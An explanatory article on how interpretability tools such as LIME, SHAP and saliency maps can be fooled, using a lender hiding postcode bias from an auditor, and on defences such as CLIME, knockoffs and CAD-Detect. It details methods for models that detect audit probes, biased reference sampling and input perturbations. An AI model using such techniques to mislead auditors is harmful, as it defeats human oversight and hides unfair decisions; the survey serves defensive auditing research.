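# Can interpretability tools withstand deliberate manipulation of their explanations?

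## What explanation tools report and who could falsify them

Interpretability tools are methods for finding out why an AI model gave a particular answer, or what some part of the model does. Researchers built them because most modern models are black boxes in practice. A neural network turns an input into an answer using thousands or millions of learned numbers, called weights, and nobody can read a reason directly from them. The output of an interpretability tool is called an explanation. Doctors, regulators and engineers use explanations to decide whether to trust a model, to look for bias, and to catch mistakes that an accuracy score does not show. These uses depend on nobody having tampered with the explanation, but since 2017 researchers have found many ways to tamper with it.

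Suppose a lender uses a model to decide on loans. The model takes in an applicant's income, existing debt, years in their current job and postcode, and returns a score. The lender refuses applicants who score above a certain threshold. An auditor asks why it refused so many people from certain districts. The lender knows the reason, which is that the model gives heavy weight to postcode, and postcode closely tracks ethnicity in this city. It wants to keep making the same decisions because they are profitable, but to show the auditor a report that attributes them entirely to debt and income.

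### What the tools take in and give out

The most studied explanations are feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its share in the model's answer. The simplest way to get those numbers is to take a gradient, that is, to measure how fast the score changes when one feature moves by a tiny amount and the rest stay put. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, write the share of feature j as

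Iⱼ = |∂S/∂xⱼ| ÷ Σᵢ |∂S/∂xᵢ|

where S is the score and the sum runs over all features. If the gradients for income, debt and postcode are −2, 5 and 3 (and zero for years in the job), their sizes add up to 10 and the shares are 20, 50 and 30 per cent. For a photograph the features are pixels, and the tool draws the shares as a heat map over the picture, a saliency map. A plain gradient has a known weakness: once a feature has pushed the score as far as it will go, the gradient drops towards zero even though the feature mattered a great deal. A variant, integrated gradients, gets round this by adding up the gradients at many steps between a neutral reference point and the actual input. Either way the tool ordinarily needs white-box access, meaning that it can read the model's weights and internal activity.

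LIME needs only black-box access, the ability to send the model inputs and read its answers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model at all. The tool makes many altered copies of the input in question, for instance a text with some of its words deleted, and sends them to the model as probe queries. It gives each copy a weight that falls off with distance from the original, and then fits a simple linear model to the answers. The formula is

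ξ(x) = argmin over g of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the model, g a candidate explanation, πₓ the weighting by closeness to x, L the error g makes in imitating f on the weighted copies, and Ω a penalty for complicated explanations. What the user sees is a short list of features with weights.

An honest run of LIME can reveal a flaw that a classifier's accuracy doesn't show. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it scored 94 per cent on posts held back for testing. LIME's list for one post contained the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the message headers. Our lender wants to prevent this kind of discovery.

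SHAP also uses probe queries, but it calculates each feature's share with a formula from game theory, treating the features as players who together produce the score. To find the share of debt, it compares the score with and without debt for every combination of the other features (eight combinations when there are three others) and takes a weighted average of the differences, called the Shapley value. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from reference data, a sample of ordinary inputs. The shares then add up to the difference between this applicant's score and the average score over that sample. They therefore depend on the choice of sample, which somebody has to supply.

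Other tools don't report shares. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to differ for the decision to change, for example that this applicant would have had the loan with £4,000 less debt. The tool takes the model and one application and searches for a similar application with the opposite outcome. A surrogate model is a simpler model, often a short list of if-then rules, that someone fits to the original model's answers on many inputs and then offers as an explanation of the original. The usual measure of a surrogate is fidelity, the proportion of inputs on which it matches the original's answer.

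Two further tools examine the inside of the network. Feature visualisation generates an image that excites one part of the network, such as a single artificial neuron, as strongly as possible, which gives a clue to what that part responds to. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first one's internal activity as a few active features, each ideally representing one concept. Neither tool would help much with a model that takes four numbers from a form, but they could help if the lender used a language model to read applicants' letters and the auditor wanted to know whether something like "foreign-sounding name" was active inside it when it recommended refusal.

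### Where somebody can interfere

Each of these tools depends on an input, a model and a system connecting the two, and a dishonest party can tamper with any of them. Noppel and Wressnegger's *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge") sorts the published attacks by whether the adversary alters the input, the model or the whole system that returns answers and explanations. Baniecki and Biecek's *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) also counts changes to the data behind an explanation, which makes the reference sample another target.

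Researchers have most often studied attacks that alter the input. The adversary makes a change too small for a person to notice, chosen so that the explanation changes. Finding such a change usually requires the model's gradients, and therefore its weights, although Baniecki and Biecek also list attacks that only query the model, repeatedly varying the most effective changes to find better ones. Applicants can alter inputs because they fill in the forms, and the lender can too if it prepares the files that the auditor will examine.

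Tampering with the reference data leaves both the model and the applicant's file untouched. In Baniecki and Biecek's notation, where g is the explanation tool and X the data it works from,

X → X′ ⟹ g(f, X) ≠ g(f, X′).

Here the adversary needs little more than control over the sample. A lender that gives the auditor "a representative selection of past applicants" has that control and doesn't need to invent any applicants. Baniecki and Biecek describe a method that picks a biased sample of real records while keeping it as close as possible to the full data, so that the bias is hard to detect.

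To alter the model, an adversary needs access to its weights or its training. The adversary can then slightly adjust an existing model, build a new one from scratch, or plant a backdoor, which is a hidden rule triggered by a particular pattern in the input. Both the lender and an outside firm that trains the model for the lender can do all this.

Someone who controls the whole system holds the strongest position in Noppel and Wressnegger's scheme and needs the least skill. If the auditor sends applications to the lender's server and receives a decision and an explanation for each, the lender can compute the decisions with the real model and the explanations with a different, fair one. This is one way of fairwashing, which means using a chosen or manipulated explanation to present an unfair model as fair.

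In *A View on Vulnerabilites*, Pachl, Langer and colleagues reviewed the literature up to March 2024 and found that most attacks on explanations require knowledge of the model's architecture, its weights and the explanation tool in use. They conclude that developers and malicious insiders are best placed to carry out these attacks. The lender is an insider and already has this knowledge. A lone applicant with a doctored form would struggle to get it, and is therefore a less pressing worry than the volume of research on altered inputs might suggest.

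The auditor's access determines how many of these ways to falsify an explanation remain. If she brings her own reference data, the lender no longer chooses it. If she receives the model's weights, she can compute the explanations herself and need not trust the server, provided the weights belong to the model that actually decides on loans.

### What the adversary wants

Noppel and Wressnegger also classify attacks by what they change and what they leave alone. Attacks that alter the answer and pay no attention to the explanation are an older subject and fall outside their scheme, which leaves three aims:

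| Aim | Answer | Explanation | At the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving manipulation | stays | changes | The same people get refusals, and postcode drops out of the report |
| Explanation-preserving manipulation | changes | stays normal | A doctored application gets a loan, and the reasons on file look ordinary |
| Dual manipulation | changes | changes | A doctored application gets a loan, and the reasons on file point somewhere harmless |

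The lender in our example wants to change only the explanation, but a fraudster would more likely want a different answer with an innocent-looking explanation. Pachl and colleagues imagine someone altering a bank's fraud detection network so that it classifies fraudulent transactions as legitimate and the LIME or SHAP output seems to justify that decision.

Noppel and Wressnegger argue that defending against one of the three aims can make another easier to achieve. Suppose a toolmaker guarantees that small changes to an application never change the explanation much, a kind of robustness for which researchers have several formal definitions. This hinders anyone who wants to change the explanation and keep the decision, but it helps the fraudster, who wants to change the decision and keep the explanation. The toolmaker could instead require the explanation to change sharply whenever the decision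 changes, but that makes the task easier for an adversary who wants to change both. Noppel and Wressnegger consider the extent of these conflicts an open question. A claim that a tool is "robust" therefore means little unless we know which of these adversaries it is robust against.

### The condition that the decisions stay the same

An adversary who changes the model cannot change it freely. If the lender's altered model started refusing different people, the lender would lose money and the auditor might notice. Noppel and Wressnegger express the constraint through the agreement rate between the original model F and the altered model F̃, the same quantity as the fidelity of a surrogate:

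fid_P(F, F̃) = Pr[F(x) = F̃(x)], for x drawn from P

1 − fid_P(F, F̃) ≤ ε

P is the population of inputs used to compare the two models, and ε is the largest share of those inputs on which the adversary can let the models disagree. If P consists of 10,000 past applications and ε = 0.01, the altered model may decide at most 100 of them differently from the original.

They also give a looser version, which requires only that the altered model's accuracy fall by no more than ε. Two models that are each right about 90 per cent of applicants can disagree about 20 per cent of them, if their mistakes fall on different people. A lender that must match its old decisions applicant by applicant therefore has much less room to alter its model than one that must only stay as accurate as before.

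How strictly the condition constrains the altered model depends on the choice of P. Noppel and Wressnegger define agreement in general over all possible inputs. Baniecki and Biecek define it over the inputs in a data set, which is closer to what an auditor with a file of past applications can check. Real applications fill only a small region, called the data manifold, of all the combinations a form allows. For example, no 19-year-old has spent forty years in their present job. The altered model can behave in any way on inputs outside this region without reducing its agreement on the data set, and some of the auditor's tools, such as LIME and SHAP, can query the model on such inputs.

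A lender that controls the whole system can easily meet the condition because, as Noppel and Wressnegger observe, agreement is perfect if the original model keeps supplying the decisions.

### Wrong, unstable or falsified

Suppose the auditor's tool reports that postcode hardly matters, and she later finds that it does. The lender may have cheated, but the same report could also arise in at least two innocent ways.

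An explanation may be unfaithful by accident, because the tool's format cannot express what the model does. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". LIME explains images by the presence or absence of patches, and no single patch is responsible for a tint that covers the whole picture. They add that where a model's behaviour is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. For example, a lender's model might refuse both unusually small and unusually large loans, and a straight line fitted across that whole range can give loan size a weight near zero. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the probe answers and showing the user that figure too, a sensible check that would catch many such cases.

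An explanation may also be unstable, changing when nothing of substance has changed. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same applicant can produce different lists. Ribeiro and colleagues considered their method fairly robust to this sampling noise. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes that, and identifies several sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation that users should not overlook. Gradient methods have their own instability. Ghorbani and colleagues randomly moved every pixel value in their test photographs up or down by 8. Between the original and the noisy picture, the 1,000 most important pixels overlapped by less than 30 per cent on average. The broad shape of the heat map mostly survived, so the change would look smaller to the eye than this figure suggests.

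Falsification is error that someone chose deliberately. Ghorbani and colleagues compared deliberate changes with random noise, and their clearest numbers are for influence functions, which explain an answer by ranking the training examples that most affected it. Random noise of about size 10 lowered the correlation between the old and new rankings to 0.8. A deliberate change of size 8 left only two of the top five examples in place, and the old and new influences were essentially uncorrelated. Any report of a successful attack needs a noise baseline like this, because without one readers can't tell how much of the damage random noise would have caused.

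A falsified explanation can still be accurate, so even a good test of accuracy may not expose it. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that this is true of their own attack. A saliency map measures how sensitive the network is at one exact input. The attack alters the photograph slightly, which changes the network's sensitivity, and the map shows the new sensitivity correctly. They therefore attribute the fragility to the network rather than the map. The auditor is still misled, because she takes the map to describe the picture in general.

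This makes it hard for an auditor to tell the faults apart. Running LIME again with more samples will stabilize an unstable list, but it will do nothing against a lender whose server answers from a different model. That lender's false explanations may be more stable than explanations of its real model, since a simple decoy is easy to explain. A fit score can reveal that a tool approximates a model poorly, but it measures fit to the server's answers, whichever model produced them. People do not reliably notice manipulation either. Baniecki and Biecek report an experiment in which 140 crowdworkers made 3,500 judgements about whether a model had classified film reviews correctly. The explanations shown for some judgements were artificially manipulated, and many workers were deceived.

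### Attacks and defences since 2017

Baniecki and Biecek credit Ghorbani and colleagues' October 2017 paper as the first to propose an adversarial attack on explanation methods. That attack altered the photographs given to a model. By 2019 other groups were retraining networks to produce misleading heat maps, and in 2020 researchers attacked LIME and SHAP using credit and criminal-justice data. By 2022 there were also attacks on concept-based explanations, which relate an answer to human ideas such as "stripes". Baniecki and Biecek's 2023 survey covered more than 50 papers, and Noppel and Wressnegger published another survey in 2024. Pachl and colleagues reviewed more than 70 publications, but they included work that uses explanations to attack a model's answers or the privacy of its training data. New attacks are still appearing. *eXIAA* (2025) presents another way to change images that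 disrupts the explanation, is invisible to the eye and leaves the classification largely unchanged.

Noppel and Wressnegger call defences for explanations scarce compared with the very large literature on protecting a model's answers. They knew of no work on cleaning training data to prevent attacks on explanations, no tests of cleaning suspicious inputs for this purpose, and no in-depth work on detecting models altered to mislead an explanation tool. They guess that many methods from the older work on protecting answers would carry over to explanations.

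Baniecki and Biecek's tables list 25 papers on attacks (two of which concern privacy) and 21 on defences, but the defences concentrate on a few kinds of attack. Eleven target attacks that alter images, five answer the 2020 attack on LIME and SHAP, two answer an attack on counterfactual explanations, and three name no particular attack. Baniecki and Biecek found no clear defence against backdoors, several kinds of data poisoning (tampering with the data behind a model or an explanation), or attacks on explanations of language models. As of 2023, these gaps included the case of a lender who hands over a slanted sample of past applicants.

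The existing defences had also faced only weak tests. Researchers who work on protecting a model's answers routinely test a defence against an adaptive adversary, one who knows how the defence works and designs the manipulation to get past it. Baniecki and Biecek described that threat as unexplored for explanations. A defence that stops older attacks may not stop newer ones, and a lender at risk of losing a fair-lending case can be expected to look for them.

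## LIME and SHAP: explanations built from test queries

LIME and SHAP build their explanations entirely from a model's outputs on probe queries. The probes are invented cases, so no one's loan depends on their scores, and a dishonest lender can have the model score them in whatever way produces the most favorable explanation.

### How the two tools build their probes

For tabular data, LIME starts from the record the auditor wants explained and puts every field on a common scale. It makes each probe by adding random noise to every field independently, so a 30-year-old with five years in the job can turn into a 22-year-old with fifteen. LIME weights probes by their distance from the original record, without checking whether such a person could exist.

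In its comparisons with and without a field, SHAP overwrites the missing values from the reference data. For a set S of kept fields it estimates the score as

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

where x_S stands for the kept values and X_rest for the values of the other fields in a randomly chosen reference record. Overwriting ignores the ways in which fields depend on one another. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, give the example of a large house whose price SHAP hides. The tool fills in prices from the whole data set, including those of small houses, and so creates large houses at prices that no large house would fetch.

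Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, examined how far LIME's probes stray from the data. They generated probes from COMPAS, a data set of 6,172 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their risk scores for reoffending. They then reduced the probes and the real records to two dimensions and plotted them. The two groups formed visibly different clouds, even though the plot left out most of the detail. A classifier that sees all the fields can tell them apart more easily than someone looking at the plot.

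### One rule for people and another for probes

If software can tell a probe from a real record, a model can treat the two differently. In Slack and colleagues' notation the manipulated model is

e(x) = f(x) if x comes from the real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

where f is the biased rule and ψ a harmless one. Real people get the decisions of f. LIME and SHAP build their explanations mostly from the answers of ψ.

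Slack and colleagues tried this on COMPAS, on a German data set of 1,000 loan applicants, and on Communities and Crime, which describes 1,994 American communities. Their biased rule used only race, or gender in the German data, and the harmless rule used one or two unrelated fields. LIME failed almost completely. When the harmless rule used one unrelated field, LIME ranked that field first for every held-out record in COMPAS and Communities and Crime, and for 91 per cent in the German data. In one defendant's explanation, the weight on race went from −0.42 to zero, and the unrelated field received a weight of 0.42.

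SHAP resisted the manipulation slightly better than LIME. The sensitive field lost first place for every record in Communities and Crime, 85 per cent in the German data and 84 per cent in COMPAS. When the harmless rule combined two unrelated fields, the figures dropped to 71 per cent for Communities and Crime and 67 per cent for COMPAS. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's requirement that the shares add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread the credit when no single field accounts for it.

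The manipulation aimed at SHAP also changed decisions. The models built to fool LIME made the same decision as the biased rule on every held-out record, but those built to fool SHAP did so on only 91 per cent of records in COMPAS, 80 per cent in the German data and 75 per cent in Communities and Crime. About 20 of 100 held-out German applicants would therefore get a different decision, so a lender that can tolerate changes in at most 1 per cent of its decisions could not use such a model.

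How well the trick works depends on how well the model recognises probes. Slack and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of probes that a detector catches with the share of flagged inputs that are probes. A perfect detector scores 1. LIME kept reporting race until the score reached about 0.8, then abruptly stopped. SHAP's explanations began to worsen at about 0.45, but gradually, and only a very accurate detector hid race from them completely.

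The manipulation worked equally well when Slack and colleagues varied the width of LIME's neighbourhood or changed the number of clusters that SHAP used as reference data from ten to five or fifteen. Switching tools did help, because models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. An auditor therefore gains some protection by running both and not announcing which she will use, at least until lenders prepare for both.

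These test models are extreme. If a model used only race, an auditor could discover this by tabulating its decisions on real records by race, without an explanation tool. Auditors need explanations more when a model combines a forbidden field with legitimate fields that correlate with it, and Slack and colleagues did not test how well the trick hides this kind of partial bias.

### A worked example with three fields

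Suppose each record has three yes/no fields: G for group, I for income and a third field, W. In real records, W is 1 when exactly one of G and I is 1, and 0 otherwise. Only four combinations of (G, I, W) therefore occur: (0,0,0), (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,0). An unmanipulated model returns G. A manipulated model returns G on those four combinations and I on all others, so the two models give the same output for every real record.

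In this example, SHAP explains the record (1,0,1) and fills in omitted fields from a single baseline record, (0,0,0). If SHAP keeps only G, the probe is (1,0,0), which matches no real record. The honest model returns 1, while the manipulated model returns the value of I, which is 0. The manipulated model returns 1 only when SHAP keeps both G and W, because otherwise the probe is not a real record with G equal to 1. SHAP therefore gives G and W a share of 1/2 each for the manipulated model, since neither field changes the output without the other. For the honest model, it gives G a share of 1.

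Using more reference records, even real ones, does not prevent this. With all four as reference data, SHAP still creates impossible records by mixing their values with the applicant's. The auditor can avoid the mixing by averaging the answers, for each set of kept fields, over only the real records that match the applicant on those fields. The average over all four records is 1/2. Matching on G, which is 1, raises it to 1. Matching on only I or only W leaves it at 1/2, but matching on both leaves a single record and raises the average to 1.

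| How SHAP fills the gaps | Honest model: G, I, W | Manipulated model: G, I, W |
|---|---|---|
| From the baseline (0,0,0) | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| From all four real records, with mixing | 1/2, 0, 0 | 3/8, −1/8, 1/4 |
| From matching real records only | 1/3, 1/12, 1/12 | 1/3, 1/12, 1/12 |

In the last row the two models get the same explanation because SHAP now queries them only on records where they agree. G again has the largest share, but I and W each get 1/12 even for the honest model, which never reads them, because G can be inferred from the two together. An auditor who took these shares literally would accuse an honest lender of using fields that its model ignores. Researchers disagree about whether SHAP should work this way, and much of the work on defences tries to keep the probes realistic without crediting unused fields.

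### Bringing the probes closer to the data

Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, keep the mixing but prefer reference records that resemble the applicant. Their Neighbourhood SHAP replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

v(S) ≈ Σᵢ dᵢ f(x_S, xᵢ_rest) ÷ Σᵢ dᵢ, with dᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ² ÷ σ²)

Here Dᵢ is the distance between the applicant and reference record i on the overwritten fields, and σ, the bandwidth, sets the size of the neighbourhood. At σ = 0.5, a record at distance 0.25 has a weight of 0.78 and one at distance 1 has a weight of 0.02. The mixed records with the most weight therefore combine similar people, so they are more likely to describe a possible person. This works only if the data have some continuity. In the three-field example, changing any one field of a real record makes an impossible record, so even close neighbours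 can produce impossible mixtures.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues repeated Slack and colleagues' set-up on COMPAS for 10 randomly chosen people. With σ = 0.5, the unrelated field had no effect on Neighbourhood SHAP, and race received a larger share of the attribution than under ordinary SHAP. The result is little more than encouraging, because the sample was small and the biased rule used only race.

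Neighbourhood SHAP also measures something different from ordinary SHAP. In data on bicycle hire, the two gave temperature opposite signs on one hot day. Both were right, because warmth attracts riders in general but stops doing so at the top of the range. The difference matters for our auditor because, if people who resemble an applicant mostly live in the same district, comparing the applicant with them will reveal little about the effect of postcode, even where postcode decides who gets a loan. The shares also shrink to zero as σ does. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting them over a range of bandwidths, which requires no further queries. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, say it is unclear how these explanations compare in quality with those of ordinary SHAP.

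A second approach lets an expert specify which records are possible. *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, by Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, introduces CLIME, a version of LIME that accepts rules written as a logical formula. For a bank's customer data, the rules included that students are unmarried and under 35, and that customers the bank has never contacted have no date of last contact. CLIME then draws its test queries from the combinations that satisfy the formula, all with equal or almost equal probability. Adding the rules changed two of the five fields ranked most important in one customer's explanation.

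In the three-field example, the single rule W = G xor I allows exactly the four real records. A linear fit to either the honest or the manipulated model's answers on those records gives G a weight of 1 and the other fields 0. CLIME therefore gives the right answer here, with no credit to fields the honest model never uses. This requires records varied enough for a linear fit to separate the fields, which is impossible when one field is a weighted sum of others.

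CLIME can also estimate its own fidelity to within a chosen margin and with a chosen probability, so an auditor can check how closely the linear model matches the model it explains over the permitted records. Carmichael and Scheirer accept that CLIME reduces the effect of Slack and colleagues' manipulation, but object that it needs handmade rules and discrete data. The rules can also permit records that are possible but unlikely. A 90-year-old married customer with a new manual job may satisfy every rule the expert thought of, and a detector could still mark that record as a probable probe.

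Blesch, Wright and Watson (2023), in *Unfooling SHAP and SAGE*, propose filling the gaps in SHAP's test queries with knockoffs. A knockoff is a synthetic version of a field, built so that swapping any set of fields with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged. If the knockoffs are exact, the mixed records are statistically the same as real ones, and no detector can do better than guessing, however much its maker knows about the defence. No other defence of LIME or SHAP has so strong an argument behind it, but the argument assumes exact knockoffs, and in practice software has to estimate them from data.

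Knockoffs also have a drawback, which is most severe in the three-field example. I and W together fix the value of G, so an exact knockoff of G can only be a copy of G, and the same is true of I and W. Every probe is then the applicant's own record, so the model's answer never changes and SHAP gives all three fields a share of zero. The manipulation fails, but the auditor learns nothing about the model.

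Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja replace the crude probes with records from a data generator, a program that learns the patterns in the training data and produces similar new records. The most successful of the three generators they tried, TreeEnsemble, builds a collection of decision trees from the data. To create a record, it follows a random path down a tree, setting fields as it goes, and draws the remaining fields from the real values found at the end of the path. For example, if the fields set along the path describe a large house, the price is drawn from the prices of real large houses.

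Against the original manipulation, this change raised the share of COMPAS defendants for whom LIME identified race as the most important field from 0 to 100 per cent. For SHAP, the share rose from 43 to 93 per cent. On models that had not been manipulated, the new SHAP explanations hardly differed from the old ones. The new LIME explanations differed considerably, so an auditor who switches generators cannot compare her new LIME reports with earlier ones.

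### Checking the answers for a second rule

Carmichael and Scheirer leave the probes unchanged and look for signs that the model treats them differently from real records. They assume that a model usually gives similar records the same answer. Suppose the biased rule refuses everyone in a cluster of similar applicants. If the model approves a probe in the middle of that cluster, the approval is a sign that the model may be treating the probe differently.

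Their procedure for detecting manipulation, CAD-Detect, works as follows.

1. The auditor collects real records of her own, which the lender is unlikely to have used in training, and divides them into two groups.
2. She sends the first group to the model and stores the answers.
3. For any later query, she finds its nearest neighbours in the first group and measures the typical distance to those with the same answer, d_same, and to those with the other answer, d_other. The query's score is d_other ÷ (d_other + d_same).
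4. She scores the second group of real records, and then the probes that LIME or SHAP generates from them.
5. She compares the two sets of scores. If the probes have many more low scores than the real records, she concludes that the model is using a second rule.

If the neighbours with the same answer are at a distance of 3 and those with the other answer are at a distance of 1, the score is 0.25, which is suspicious. To compare the probes' scores with the real records' scores, Carmichael and Scheirer plot the proportion of scores below each level for each set. They then subtract the area under the real records' curve from the area under the probes' curve and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

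CAD-Defend uses the same scores to repair an explanation. It generates the usual probes around one applicant, discards those that score below a cut-off set from the real records, and generates replacements until it has enough. LIME or SHAP then builds its explanation from the remaining probes, on which the model behaves roughly as it does with real people.

Carmichael and Scheirer tested both procedures on Slack and colleagues' three data sets, with five manipulated models and three unmanipulated ones for each tool. For SHAP, any threshold between 0 and 0.12 separated the two groups perfectly. For LIME, the threshold had to lie between 0.11 and 0.12. LIME's probes are so unrealistic that even unmanipulated models produce odd outputs. The unmanipulated COMPAS model had a difference of 0.11, and the manipulated models for Communities and Crime had 0.12. An auditor has to set the threshold before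 knowing which models are manipulated, and a margin of 0.01 leaves almost no room for error. The test models were also simple rules based on one or two fields, so these results give little idea of how often a complicated unmanipulated model would be wrongly flagged.

Despite that narrow margin, the repair worked well. Carmichael and Scheirer scored how closely each explanation's ranking matched the fields the model actually used. For LIME on COMPAS, the strongest manipulation reduced the score from 0.31 to 0.10, and CAD-Defend restored it to 0.31. For SHAP on the German data, manipulation reduced the score from 0.24 to 0.12, and CAD-Defend raised it to 0.27. The detector lost little accuracy when it had only a tenth of the COMPAS records to learn from, which matters because an auditor may have few real cases.

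The method depends on neighbouring records having the same answer. In the three-field example, every impossible record is one change away from three real ones, and those three never all have the same answer. With three neighbours, either answer then scores exactly 1/2, so the manipulated model looks no more anomalous than the honest one. Neighbours in real data rarely disagree this much, but they would disagree more if the decision depended on combinations of fields.

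Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, tried to exploit the different ways LIME and SHAP fail by multiplying each field's LIME value by its SHAP value. In tests on COMPAS, explanation accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the adversary's detector reached an F1 score of about 0.75, and then fell gradually. Chauhan and colleagues argue that the SHAP value can serve as a scaling factor because it lies between 0 and 1. But SHAP values can be negative, as the three-field example shows, and the product of two negative values is positive. Multiplication can also fail when only one tool is fooled. If the manipulation reduces LIME's weight on race to zero, as it did for the defendant in Slack and colleagues' example, the product is zero whatever the SHAP value. An auditor would do better to read the LIME and SHAP values side by side.

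### Adversaries who prepare for the defence

A lender that knows auditors have improved their probes can train its model to recognise the new ones. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tested this by giving the adversary the same data generators as the defence and trying nearly every combination. The table shows how often the sensitive field ranked first in the explanation, so higher figures are better for the auditor.

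| Data and tool | Old probes, adversary expects old | TreeEnsemble probes, adversary expects old | TreeEnsemble probes, adversary expects TreeEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, LIME | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| COMPAS, SHAP | 43% | 93% | 20% |
| German Credit, LIME | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| German Credit, SHAP | 10% | 28% | 0% |
| Communities and Crime, LIME | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Communities and Crime, SHAP | 18% | 24% | 0% |

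LIME with TreeEnsemble withstands the prepared adversary on two of the three data sets. SHAP does worse against that adversary than it did with its old probes. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suggest this is because SHAP combines parts of the generated record, which may be plausible on its own, with parts of the applicant's. Both tools fail on Communities and Crime. Its 100 fields include population shares that must add up to one, and the generators probably miss such strict relations while the adversary's detector picks them up. According to the paper's own tables, the claim in its title that better sampling can prevent deception holds for LIME on some data but not for SHAP.

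The prepared adversary succeeds, but it applies its biased rule to fewer real people. As probes and real records become harder to tell apart, its detector mistakes more real people for probes and gives them the harmless rule. In the COMPAS test with SHAP, the model prepared for TreeEnsemble applied its biased rule to only 43 per cent of real defendants, compared with 80 per cent for the model prepared for the old probes. A lender in that position would have hidden its rule partly by using it less. Its decisions would no longer match its old ones, and the auditor could discover that from a file of past cases. The defence therefore has some value even where the explanations still mislead.

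Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja also tested IME, an older tool that computes Shapley values by direct sampling, without SHAP's linear fit. IME still ranked the sensitive field first for 77 per cent of the COMPAS records and 67 per cent of the German ones when the adversary was trained on IME's own test queries, but for only 8 per cent in Communities and Crime. IME is also slow, needing about 45,000 samples on average to explain a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, on COMPAS. That could be prohibitive for an auditor who pays for each query or whose volume of queries might alert the lender.

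The other defences have been tested less. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues trained two kinds of detector on mixed records drawn from neighbourhoods of various sizes, and both performed significantly worse as the neighbourhoods shrank. This is a fair test of whether somebody could learn to recognise the new probes, but it does not show how a model equipped with such a detector would perform in an audit. Carmichael and Scheirer assume an adversary who does not know which tool the auditor uses or when she will use it. They did not consider an adversary who switches to the harmless rule only occasionally, and they cite earlier work in which infrequent manipulation was difficult to detect. Chauhan and colleagues say that they trained no detector against SHLIME and that this limits their results. A preprint of August 2026 claims a new way for manipulated models to evade this kind of scrutiny.

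### Choosing the reference data

All the manipulations so far require a specially built model, but a lender that supplies SHAP's reference data can manipulate the explanation without changing its model. Suppose the model adds 20 points of risk for living in a certain district, whatever the other fields contain. For an applicant from that district, SHAP attributes 20 × (1 − p) points to postcode, where p is the proportion of the reference sample that lives there. If 30 per cent of all past applicants live there, a representative sample gives postcode 14 points. If the lender instead selects genuine records so that 90 per cent of the sample lives there, SHAP correctly calculates only 2 points.

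An auditor would probably notice a sample that lopsided. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022) describes a subtler method, in which the adversary repeatedly draws samples and checks whether comparing the model's outputs on the sample and on the full data would reveal the bias. Passing such a comparison therefore gives an auditor little assurance, since the lender may have run the same check first. The method has two acknowledged limits. It manipulates the share of only one sensitive field, and it works only on the kind of SHAP that mixes records. Most of the methods in the standard SHAP software are of that kind.

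None of the defences against recognisable probes addresses this problem, because the model gives the same answers throughout. A proof that the lender computed SHAP correctly would not help either if the lender had chosen the sample. The obvious remedy is for the auditor to draw the sample at random from the complete list of past applicants, using a rule she fixed before seeing any explanations. She would need a right of access to that list. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja call for the law to require access to the training data of sensitive models so that good generators can be trained, and the same access would let the auditor draw her sample.

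If the lender compiles the complete list, it can leave people out of the list instead. The auditor could check the list against records that the lender cannot easily alter, such as complaints from refused applicants or figures already filed with a regulator. Random sampling also doesn't stop the model from recognising probes. In the three-field example, the second row of the table weights all four real records equally, which is as impartial as a sample can be, and the manipulated model still lowers G's share from 1/2 to 3/8.

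The auditor also has to choose among legitimate reference samples. The auditor can compare a refused applicant with all applicants, or only with people on similar incomes who got their loans, and each comparison shows what set her apart from that group. In a discrimination case, the second may be more informative. If the auditor leaves the choice to the lender, the lender can pick the comparison that makes it look best without falsifying anything.

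## Gradient explanations and altered inputs

An auditor who has the model's weights can compute the gradient at the applicant's real record instead of using probe queries, which leaves no invented cases for the model to detect. But the gradient can differ greatly between two almost identical records, and whoever prepares the record can exploit this.

In 2017, Ghorbani and colleagues scrambled saliency maps by making tiny changes to photographs. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues also chose which map would appear, in one case a line of text announcing the manipulation. For their main test, they drew pairs of photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and altered one photograph in each pair so that its map resembled the other's. They did this 100 times for each of six explanation methods. The network's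 classification never changed, and its class probabilities typically moved by about 0.001. Three other network designs gave comparable results.

### Why a small change can redraw the map

Inputs that get the same score form a surface in the space of possible inputs, much as points at the same altitude form a contour line on a hillside. The gradient is perpendicular to that surface. To change the explanation but keep the score, an adversary moves the input along the surface to a point where the gradient has a different direction. This is impossible if the surface is flat, but may take only a very small change to the input if the surface is strongly curved.

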